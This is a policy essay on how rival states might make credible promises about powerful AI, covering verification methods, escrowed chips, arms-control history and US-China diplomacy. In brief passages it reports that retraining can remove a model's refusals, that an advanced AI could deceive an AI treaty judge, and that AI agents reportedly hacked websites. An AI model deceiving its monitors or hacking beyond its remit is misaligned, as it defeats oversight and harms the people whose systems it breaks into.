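Reducible costs are more promising. The state pays them up front and recovers them if it keeps its promise, like a tenant's deposit. If B would forfeit a deposit of 60 by attacking A, an aggressive B would lose more than it gained. This deterrent does not depend on voters' consciences or on other countries' strength. But the deposit has to be worth more than the gain from dominance. If the takeoff raised that gain to 500, a deposit of 60 would no longer deter an aggressive B.

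### Giving up the ability to attack

In 1960 the strategist Thomas Schelling suggested that a country about to get an unbeatable surprise-attack weapon might want to renounce it, if it could find a way, to keep a desperate enemy from striking first. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) quotes the passage to show that the fear of such a shift in power is not new. Patell and Guest use "foreclosure guarantee" to mean a step that would make it difficult or impossible for a state to crush its rivals, whatever its leaders later wanted.

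A country could make its promise more believable by building AI that lacks the most threatening abilities, such as designing new superweapons, or AI that has them but refuses to use them against other countries. Delaney thinks an AI unwilling to help its host country disempower others would be a strong remedy.

Nobody knows how to build such an AI reliably. Users still get AI systems to do things the developers have forbidden, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. B would therefore have to prove that its AI was safe when it was built and that nobody had altered it since. Even an AI that refused to design weapons might make discoveries in physics or biology that people could turn into weapons, and blocking all such research would mean giving up many of AI's benefits.

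The AI could also help build a successor that did not refuse. Patell and Guest suggest that each generation might help build only successors with the same restriction. But this would require an AI whose goals its owners could not change, which would be dangerous if those goals turned out to be wrong. A government could also use the technique to lock in principles much worse than respect for sovereignty.

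### What the United States could do now

Some measures would not need a technical breakthrough. Patell and Guest expect each to be inadequate alone but think several together might reassure rivals.

Regular diplomacy would give rivals some evidence of American aims and show whether those aims were changing. It would also help Washington find out whether its promises were working before a rival did anything drastic. But private assurances require no sacrifice, so a government planning a betrayal would offer them too.

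AI companies could write respect for sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how they want their AI to behave. The government could limit who may use an AI without this principle, and make any change to the principle public. These rules would make an attack somewhat harder, although a determined president could probably remove them.

To oversee the most sensitive weapons, presidents could appoint people with a long record of caring about sovereignty. But foreign governments might not notice such appointments, and nobody can tell from an official's record how they would behave with overwhelming power.

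New weapons designed with AI would probably come under Special Access Programs, the Pentagon's rules for its most closely guarded secrets. The defence secretary can currently restrict information about some of these programmes to a few people in Congress. The United States could remove that power for weapons derived from AI and declare that it would use them only in response to aggression. A rival would still have to rely on American politicians to report on weapons it could not see. It might also take the new rules as a sign that such weapons were about to appear.

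Congress could insist on being consulted, or on holding a vote, before any first strike, but recent administrations have resisted such limits. The US government argued in 2011 that its air strikes on Libya did not count as "hostilities" under the law that limits unauthorised military action to 60 days. The Trump administration said that its 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear programme did not need Congress's approval. A new law would also need careful wording. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an attack with AI weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Covert action is another gap, since a president can limit advance notice of it to eight members of Congress.

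Suppose A starts with a q of 0.5 and each weak measure removes a fifth of the remaining chance of betrayal. One measure raises q to 0.6, which is enough to keep the peace if the power shift has an even chance of happening. If the shift is certain, keeping the peace takes five measures. This assumes that the measures would fail independently, but a president with a friendly Congress could undo most of them in a few weeks. American measures of this kind are probably worth having while rivals are unsure that a decisive advantage is possible, but they would do little to prevent war if a rival were certain of it.

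### Chips abroad, defensive weapons and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also discuss three much more radical ideas, which they think the United States would be very unlikely to accept today.

The first is escrow, in which an independent party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps its promise. Money is a poor choice because an aggressive state could wait to get it back and then attack. AI chips may be better. The United States could house many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely as long as it kept its promise. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them.

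Rivals would want to know that the chips had stayed in place. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes one way to check, by timing how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server nearby. A harder problem is that a state strong enough to crush its rival might also be strong enough to take its chips back. The host could destroy them as soon as it saw an attack, so the United States would have to strike the rival and the host at the same moment. Chips also go out of date quickly, so the United States would have to keep sending new ones. Few countries would be acceptable as hosts to both Washington and Beijing.

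Active shields, an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, are weapons with built-in limits that prevent their use for attack. An interceptor, for example, could be built to fire only after its sensors confirm an enemy launch. Such weapons would reassure A only if they made up a large part of B's arsenal and A knew that B had not removed the limits or built other weapons without them. Each side would also have a reason to deceive the sensors. B might fake an attack to unlock its weapons, and A might hide a real one to keep them locked.

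A simpler limit would be easier to trust. A missile that disables itself over a rival's territory only has to determine its location, not who started a war. States already put locks on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised launches, although the locks restrain individual officers, not the government.

Even a purely defensive weapon may be threatening, as American scientists argued about missile defences in the 1960s. Active shields would therefore be most reassuring for conventional forces, or where they left A's nuclear deterrent intact.

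Automatic penalties would punish a state without anyone having to decide to. For example, a switch could cut the power to important American military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. Patell and Guest compare this to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025 and the sanctions formally returned, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. A penalty that acts on machines would not need anyone's cooperation, but it could also act by mistake. If the chance of a false alarm were 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in a decade would be nearly 10 per cent. A rival might also try to cause one.

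### What rivals can check

A promise is easier to believe if the side relying on it can see preparations to break it. Suppose B has to prepare before it can betray A, and A has a probability v of noticing while it can still fight. An aggressive B gets 50 by keeping its word, 100 by cheating successfully, and 40 if A catches it and goes to war. Cheating is then worth 100 − 60v to B on average, so B does better to keep its word if v is above five sixths. If successful cheating were worth 500 to B, v would have to be above about 98 per cent.

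Weaker checks still make A more willing to wait. If v is one half and A is betrayed, A has an even chance of being able to fight for its 40 instead of losing everything. When the shift is certain, this lowers the q that A needs from 0.8 to about 0.67.

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues assessed how well states could verify several kinds of agreement. They assumed that governments would try to cheat, that developers could spread training across many small data centres, and that the rules might cover secret military work.

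| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips or knowledge of AI's risks | Yes, if the giver can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
| Obey rules on what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Detect AI emergencies and respond to them | No | Maybe |
| Obey detailed rules on AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

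Spies may find out more about a data centre than satellites can, though a government often cannot reveal what they have learned without exposing them. It is also much easier for a state to prove that it has an ability than that it lacks one. It can demonstrate a powerful AI system, but no demonstration can show that it isn't hiding another.

Inspectors can partly get around this by counting chips. If B owns a million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 990,000, at most 10,000 are doing something unknown. That is reassuring only if 10,000 chips cannot do much harm and inspectors can also rule out secret chip factories.

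*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to catch a violation. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each independently had an even chance of catching a given violation, together they would catch it about 98 per cent of the time.

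That figure is well beyond what states could achieve now. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. The methods that rely on people are available sooner, and three of them, each with an even chance of catching a violation, would together catch about 88 per cent. But a government that gave its secret work only to loyal staff could defeat both whistleblowing and interviews. A cheat would also look for the weakest point, so near-perfect checks on declared data centres would achieve little if a hidden one had only a 30 per cent chance of being discovered.

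Baker and colleagues also limit their claims to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Most of their methods could miss a smaller project, and they are unsure whether a frontier model must run on a large scale to be dangerous.

Traditional inspections could start soonest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits to data centres as feasible now, although they need a lot of staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Stricter audits, in which inspectors visit at short notice and destroy sample chips to see what is inside, are not yet practical.

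Governments would resist inspections that revealed their secrets, and sceptics think this rules out most AI agreements. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so entangled that inspectors would have to look deep into both a country's economy and its armed forces. Harack and colleagues object that, in earlier work, Vaynman and Volpe did not consider ways to check data without revealing it.

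In the main method they propose, B's data centres would produce a cryptographic commitment for each computation, a short string that reveals nothing about the data but would not match the data if B later changed it. B would then bring the original data to a neutral data centre that both countries had built and guarded. There, the commitment would show that B had not changed the data. A's tests would then run on it, and only the result would leave the building. A would keep its tests secret so that B could not prepare an AI to pass them.

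New security features for chips would take years to design and spread, but devices attached to a data centre's network might take only months. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a version that monitors the link between a whole data centre and the outside world, so that nobody has to monitor every chip. But in *AI Verification* (April 2026), Harack was still urging governments and companies to begin serious work. A system that takes a few years to build could easily arrive after a fast takeoff.

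A's greatest fear is that B will use a permitted model to design weapons, and even a complete verification system could not rule this out. Inspectors might only be able to confirm that B had not trained a forbidden model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) focuses on limits to computing power because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write a better rule. Harack and colleagues likewise prefer agreements about the sources of power, such as chips, to agreements about its use. This is a reason to prefer promises to limit or share computing power over general promises of good behaviour when the aim is to prevent war.

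Detection also has to come early enough for A to respond. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that its methods detect violations but do not enforce anything. If A discovers the betrayal too late to respond, v is zero, however good the inspectors were.

### Whether AI could be the inspector or the judge

A computer program can examine the same data as a human inspector, report one answer and keep nothing else, whereas the inspector might also remember secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty. Both sides can read every line of the program beforehand. Harack describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which the parties inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. The demonstration used security features that some advanced chips already have. Harack thinks these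 features are probably good enough for commercial secrets but would not count on them against an attack by the United States or China.

An advanced AI inspector could read millions of records and notice suspicious patterns that nobody had thought to test for, which a simple program could not do. But people cannot check a neural network line by line, and according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the methods for understanding what happens inside one do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept. Each side would worry that the other had trained the inspector to overlook certain violations or had learned how to fool it. Using two inspectors, one from each country, would reduce this danger, but somebody would still have to decide what to do when they disagreed.

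The problem is harder for an AI judge, which would have to rule on questions such as whether a strike was really defensive or whether an unexplained data centre breaks the treaty. A dominant state can ignore a judge that only gives opinions, but if the judge controls the escrowed chips or the automatic penalties, both countries have to accept that it may make a disastrous mistake. The judge would also become less reliable just when A needed it most, because if B had pulled far ahead, it would probably have AI capable of deceiving the judge.

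For now, it is sensible to let simple programs do the checking and leave the judgements to people. Each government could still use its own advanced AI to analyse what the inspectors found, since neither would have to trust the other's system.

Delaney is interested in a different use, lie detection. If AI made it reliable, leaders signing a treaty could show that they meant to keep it. That would expose an aggressive government pretending to be peaceful. But it would not show what the next government would do, or what the same leaders would want after ten years of growing power.

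### A broken assurance and a treaty that lasted

When the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine inherited the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine had sent its last warheads to Russia by mid-1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

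The memorandum had almost none of the features that make a promise believable. It set no penalty for a breach and required little more than consultation if a dispute arose. Ukraine gave up its weapons within two years, while Russia staked nothing that it would lose by attacking. Western countries imposed sanctions in 2014 and much heavier ones in 2022, but Russia's leaders were willing to bear them. Russia's type also changed, since Boris Yeltsin signed the promise and Vladimir Putin broke it. Russia broke it without a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, which makes Hendrycks and Khoja's objection look stronger.

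Ukraine's decision to sign may still have been reasonable. Moscow controlled the launch codes, and keeping the warheads would have been expensive and isolated a poor new country. As the calculation of q suggests, a state with bad alternatives may reasonably accept a promise that it only half believes. But such a promise can still leave the weaker side exposed if the stronger side breaks it.

In 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. According to Harack and colleagues, earlier nuclear agreements had relied on each side watching the other from a distance, but under this one inspectors visited missile bases and factories.

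The inspectors had to distinguish a long-range missile the Soviet Union could keep from a banned type that closely resembled it, a problem a little like telling a permitted AI system from a forbidden one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how experts built equipment that told the missiles apart by the neutrons they emitted, with little disruption to the bases. Nobody has an equally objective test for what an AI system might do.

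The treaty also didn't depend on perfect checks. Secretary of State George Shultz told the Senate in 1988 that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but that the combined procedures would work. A few hidden missiles would not have let either country dominate the other, because both kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. If one cheated, the other would have had time to respond. In the terms used above, cheating was worth little and v was high.

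Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001. Later that decade, according to American officials, Russia began testing a missile that violated the treaty, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Russia denied the violation, and both governments had other reasons to want out, including China's growing stock of the missiles the treaty banned. The end of inspections may therefore have mattered less than the change in what the two sides wanted. Still, the treaty held for roughly two decades, longer than many of the AI takeoffs people now fear would last. An AI agreement would have trouble doing the same, because a small hidden AI project, unlike a small hidden stock of missiles, might grow into a decisive lead.

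## Getting governments and companies to agree

By early December 2026, no great power had agreed to limit its most powerful AI or to share it with a rival. The United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and, in loose terms, to keep people in charge of military decisions. A promise about AI will not work unless the people who could break it accept it, and they include many people besides the leaders who sign it.

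### Whose agreement it takes

Heads of government can accept a deal quickly. It would make their countries safer and bring them prestige, but it would also limit their freedom of action and might make them look weak at home. Armed forces would face a more predictable rival, but they would have to give up possible weapons and let foreigners near their secrets. Military leaders can delay an agreement without openly opposing it, for example by asking for one exception after another.

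A deal with an adversary would give legislators a say over a technology that leaders might otherwise handle in secret, though some would have to defend the deal to their voters. In the United States, 34 of the 100 senators can block a treaty. A president can avoid the Senate by making a less formal agreement, but the next president can easily abandon it. Barack Obama never submitted the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a treaty, and Donald Trump left it in 2018. China's legislature rarely opposes the leadership, so the Communist Party and the army matter more there.

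AI companies would have to slow down at times and show outsiders some of their work. In exchange, the rules would hold back their competitors too, so a company could spend an extra month on safety tests without falling behind.

Allies would be safer if the great powers avoided war, but they may fear that a deal will sacrifice their interests. Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen in November 2026 raised new questions among American allies about how close he was to both men, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Some allies could also obstruct an agreement, because Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies make chips or chipmaking equipment that any limit on computing power would have to cover.

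Officials then have to carry out the agreement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that support from leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless government agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next steps. Every four years, the United States also replaces many of the people who run its agencies.

### From first talks to a wider deal

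Unofficial talks are a good place to start because they commit nobody. Participants can find out what the other side means by its terms and which proposals it would reject at once. The talks can also continue when governments fall out. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports that cooperation between the U.S. and Chinese governments on AI policy has collapsed, while research ties between the countries have held up.

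Each government can then announce its own commitments without negotiating a joint text. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar cuts eight days later. This was fast, but neither side agreed to inspections, and American officials later doubted that Russia had finished its cuts. Governments have taken a similar approach to AI. The United States, Britain and France each said by 2022 that people would keep control over any use of their nuclear weapons, and China accepted the principle in a statement with the United States in 2024.

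The next step is a narrow agreement on a danger that both sides share, such as terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon. Hass and Chan report in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* that before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the US Treasury signalled that the two leaders would discuss cooperation on "security and threats from nonstate actors".

Even joint work on safety can help a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests judging each project by whether it could advance dangerous abilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm. Research on how to verify agreements carries fairly little of these risks, and governments would need it for the steps that follow.

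Those steps are to monitor the narrow agreement and then negotiate wider terms, such as limits on computing power or a share in controlling AI. These terms could draw on Mueller's point, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. A government that receives its whole reward at the start has less reason to comply.

### Whether to start with the hard question

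In August 2025, RAND published a paper on the incentives for conflict, competition and cooperation between the United States and China over AGI. It examines five problems: decisive new weapons, broad shifts in power, amateurs who can make weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability. According to RAND's *Reducing AI Risks* (2025), the paper concludes that at least some cooperation would probably help both countries avoid outcomes that neither wants, but that this would take "a deliberate and carefully calibrated diplomatic effort", which should begin now.

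The incentives probably differ a lot among the five. Each country could suffer if the other failed to control its AI or let terrorists misuse it, so both gain from preventing this. But each would also like to get a decisive weapon first. This is the main argument for starting with narrow agreements, because governments can make progress where their interests coincide without settling who will dominate.

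Keeping small promises also builds trust, though slowly. Suppose A thinks there is an even chance that B is trustworthy. A trustworthy B would keep a small promise 95 per cent of the time, but even an aggressive B would keep it 80 per cent of the time, since it would gain little by cheating. If B keeps one such promise, A's estimate rises only from 50 to 54 per cent, and after five it is about 70 per cent. It takes nine to pass 80 per cent, the level A needed in the earlier example to accept a certain shift in power. Harder promises build trust faster. If an aggressive B would keep one only 40 per cent of the time, keeping it raises A's estimate from 50 to 70 per cent.

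Another reason to raise the question of power early is that a narrow agreement can fully succeed without addressing the main cause of war. For example, China could work with the United States against bioterrorism and still fear American superintelligence. Both sides may also find it easier to agree on sharing power while they are unsure who will be ahead.

An attempt at a complete settlement now would almost certainly fail. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A public failure could make smaller agreements harder to reach.

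The best course is probably to negotiate narrow terms in public while a small group works privately on the hard ones. CNAS divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, only one has it, and both have it. The private group has to produce a draft during the first phase, before either country is clearly ahead.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

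In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Official relations on AI then got worse. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told American agencies to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that govern AI, according to China Focus.

Talks resumed in 2026. After the May summit, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up this dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are very similar, although the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and China calls it AI.

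An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. OpenAI has acknowledged that its AI agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure by accident, Beijing might think it was under attack. CISS warns that governments may find it increasingly hard to tell a malfunction from an attack. A call from Washington would give Chinese leaders an explanation to check before they responded, though it would not prove that the break-in was an accident.

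Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports a looser account from China's official news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control". Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. A person who approved hundreds of AI-selected targets in an hour, for example, would be involved but have little control.

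The nuclear talks are even further behind. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Trump wants a replacement that includes China. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, so China has less reason to accept limits, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). AI could make China even more reluctant. If a first strike destroyed 99 per cent of a country's warheads, about 50 would survive from an arsenal of 5,000 but only six from an arsenal of 600. The Pentagon expects China to have 1,000 warheads by 2030.

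Trump, Xi and Putin met together later that day and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". They also repeated the 1985 statement by Reagan and Gorbachev that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should ever fight one. The White House published the American text as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that the Chinese and Russian governments published similar versions, which differ mainly in the order of the leaders and countries. The declaration sets no date for the talks, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

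One hopeful sign was that Xi's statement before the meeting did not repeat China's traditional condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) observes. But China may not have dropped the condition. In remarks broadcast that morning, Trump said China had offered to stop building nuclear weapons if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own. Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

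Other governments have tried to reach an agreement without the great powers. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents.

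On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a Manchester Compact on human oversight of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will promote the compact when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. A week before Burnham's proposal, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

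The table lists each item's grade (full, partial or none) on four features. It includes New START as an example of a stronger agreement.

| Agreement | Who has agreed | What it forbids or requires | How others can check | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START, 2011 to 2026 | Full: the United States and Russia | Full: at most 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | Full at first: data exchanges and inspections, though inspections stopped in 2020 | Partial: a joint commission and a right to withdraw |
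| Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Partial: not Russia | Partial: human control, without a definition | None | None |
| US-China AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Full: both leading AI powers | Partial: talks, and a channel for undefined "incidents" | Partial: others can see whether the two sides meet | None |
| Trump and Xi on military AI, November 2026 | Partial: both, but in different words | Partial: a person involved in "major" operations | None | None |
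| US-China-Russia declaration, November 2026 | Full: all three | Partial: talks, without a date | None | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Partial: not the United States or China | Partial: testing and alerts, without common limits on risk | Partial: outsiders may test some models | None known |
| Manchester Compact | None yet | Proposed: human oversight and disclosure of risks | Proposed: independent checks | Not known |
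| UN framework | None yet | Still open | Proposed: independent oversight | Not known |

Some of these promises do not need a penalty. Both countries benefit if an incident channel prevents an accidental war, so each usually has a reason to use it honestly. A promise not to let AI run military operations is different, because a state might win a battle by breaking it.

The items in the table also do little to reduce the fear of a rival's dominance. None of those signed since 2024 limits how powerful a country's AI can become or gives a rival any say over it. Bessent said that the understanding on military AI would not affect the competition, and that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The agreements of 2024 to 2026 might prevent some accidents, but they give a government that expects to fall permanently behind almost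 no new reason to wait.

### A dead zone for arms control

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe explain the lack of checks. They argue that arms control works best when outsiders can tell a weapon from a civilian product, or when the technology is confined to a few places. An inspector at a nuclear power plant, for example, learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft. AI meets neither condition, because the same model may serve a bank and an army, and armies and businesses use AI for almost everything. Thorough inspections would expose too many secrets, so they place AI in the "dead zone" for arms control and reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

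They expect AI to push other weapons into the dead zone too. A crewed warship needs cabins and life support, which help observers recognise it. But a navy could add missile launchers to a self-steering cargo ship, and it would still look like a cargo ship. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, armies quickly turned commercial drones into weapons. AI could shorten such conversions from months to hours.

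Governments can choose to keep weapons visibly different from similar technology. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos to help them survive an attack, while space rockets stayed above ground. They didn't do this for arms control, but it made the missiles much easier to tell apart from the rockets.

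Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would make their military AI recognisable to inspectors, for example by adding a digital watermark, using special chips or running it on separate networks. They would audit one another and sell advanced military AI only to countries that followed the same rules. Vaynman and Volpe model the cartel on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members impose stricter conditions on outsiders. India could not buy sensitive nuclear technology from members until the group granted it an exemption in 2008.

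Companies might join for commercial reasons, as they have joined other schemes:

- Certified products can sell for more. Wood with the Forest Stewardship Council's label commands higher prices, and some large retailers will not buy wood without it.
- Exclusion can be expensive. The American chemical industry faced losses of up to $600 million a year if it stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention.
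- Governments can do some of the work. Customs officers in 86 countries help enforce the Kimberley Process, which keeps diamonds that fund wars off the market.

Armies are large customers, so the first two reasons could apply to AI. But a loss of $600 million would matter little to a company that expects AGI to earn trillions of dollars. Some countries would also have to change their competition law for the proposal to work, since a cartel of leading companies could easily use safety rules to keep out smaller rivals.

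A larger problem is that a state that planned to cheat would leave the watermark off its weapons. Inspectors would then have to search civilian systems for unmarked weapons, which is the intrusive inspection that the cartel was meant to avoid. Some newer ways of checking data without revealing it might help, but governments have not yet adopted them.

Vaynman and Volpe say their proposed cartel would work only if secret advantages don't last long, cheating doesn't bring a large gain, the rules don't expose companies' secrets, and the first state with AGI can't eliminate its adversaries. They also assume that the leading powers will reach each milestone at about the same time. A fast takeoff could break most of these conditions at once. The cartel therefore looks useful for reducing suspicion about ordinary AI weapons during a slow takeoff, but it offers little protection against one state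 suddenly pulling far ahead.

Vaynman and Volpe think a deal between two powers would include too few parties, because many countries and companies have advanced AI. But a small group that included China would do more to prevent a great-power war than a large one that left it out. Beijing might see a cartel of American allies as another attempt to contain China.

### How agreement fails, and how to notice early

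Vague wording can help leaders reach an agreement, but they may understand it differently. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, both governments described their relationship as one of "strategic stability". Liu (2026) compares their accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and finds that they meant different things by stability. The incident channel could have the same problem. An investor quoted in The Straits Times asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would answer the call. One early test is to give each side's negotiators the same ten imaginary cases and ask which ones the agreement covers. If they disagree on four of them, the text needs more work.

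An agreement can also leave out a party that could undermine it. The Paris Call does not bind either of the leading AI powers, and Russia was not part of the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Organisers can list every state and company that could do what the agreement forbids within a year, then check which of them are helping to write the text, since a party that sends nobody to the drafting sessions is unlikely to sign later.

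Domestic politics may undo an agreement that both leaders support. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Bessent's Treasury and Marco Rubio's State Department had helped draft the curbs, and that China threatened countermeasures. Such restrictions may be justified, but they make a promise of cooperation harder to believe because, as Mueller warns, foreigners usually believe a state's actions over its words when the two differ.

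In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge, The Straits Times reported. Trump has about two years left in office. An agreement is in danger if it depends on two people's friendship and no agency has a budget or legal duty to carry it out. It is also a bad sign if the leading opposition party refuses to say whether it would keep the agreement.

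Some governments sign agreements without meaning to comply. In the 1970s the Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In a milder case, Russia and four other nuclear powers stated in January 2022 that nobody should ever fight a nuclear war. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. The invasion did not violate the statement, since Russia used no nuclear weapons, but the statement was no sign of peaceful intentions. To test for bad faith, a negotiator can propose a check that takes little effort and reveals almost nothing secret. Honest governments sometimes refuse inspections to protect secrets, but a government that refuses even this check probably has another reason.

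Talks may be too slow, because AI could change enormously between meetings during a fast takeoff. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and first limited their long-range missiles nine years later. The United States and China met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China declined to continue, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. According to the Arms Control Association, the two countries had held no further meeting of that kind three years later, although officials had quietly discussed American allegations of Chinese nuclear tests.

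Negotiations may be falling behind AI progress if negotiators keep having to rewrite their definitions because new AI systems have made the old ones useless. Governments could respond by tying meetings to AI's progress instead of the calendar. For example, they could agree that their negotiators will meet within a week if an AI system passes a certain test, with authority to accept terms their leaders have already approved.

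## Combining education and commitments with deterrence, resilience and slower AI development

Education and commitments are weakest when a state is sure that its rival is about to dominate it. An honest briefing would confirm the state's fear, and a promise from the rival might not reassure it. Other policies could change the situation by making attacks less useful, discouraging attempts at dominance or slowing AI development. But some of these policies would also make promises harder to believe.

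### Protect, threaten or reassure

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller describes three ways to prevent an attack on a country's AI. The country can protect its AI so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to punish an attacker, or reassure and reward its rivals so that they would rather not attack. Commitments are a form of reassurance. Education can support all three, because a defence, threat or promise only influences decision-makers who know about it.

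Protection works even if nobody believes a country's threats or promises. But the country has to pay for it in advance, and an attacker will look for whatever is still exposed.

Threats require less additional American spending, since the United States already maintains armed forces meant to deter China. They are least convincing against attacks that are small or hard to trace. Threatening to retaliate in kind might also fail to deter a state that is losing the AI race, because it may be willing to sacrifice its own data centres if it can destroy the leader's.

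Reassurance reduces the desire to attack, but it works slowly. Mueller thinks it may be more promising with other countries than between the United States and China, at least for now.

### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely mainly on threats, an approach they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If a state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly interfering with training or, at the extreme, by bombing data centres. Hendrycks et al. think the great powers are already in this position because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

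The best argument for MAIM is that A doesn't have to trust B. A can carry out the sabotage itself before power shifts to B. The threat of sabotage could also make B more willing to accept inspections, since B would want to prove that its project was harmless.

To stop such threats from causing a war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, and to build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. MAIM therefore also requires some education and agreement.

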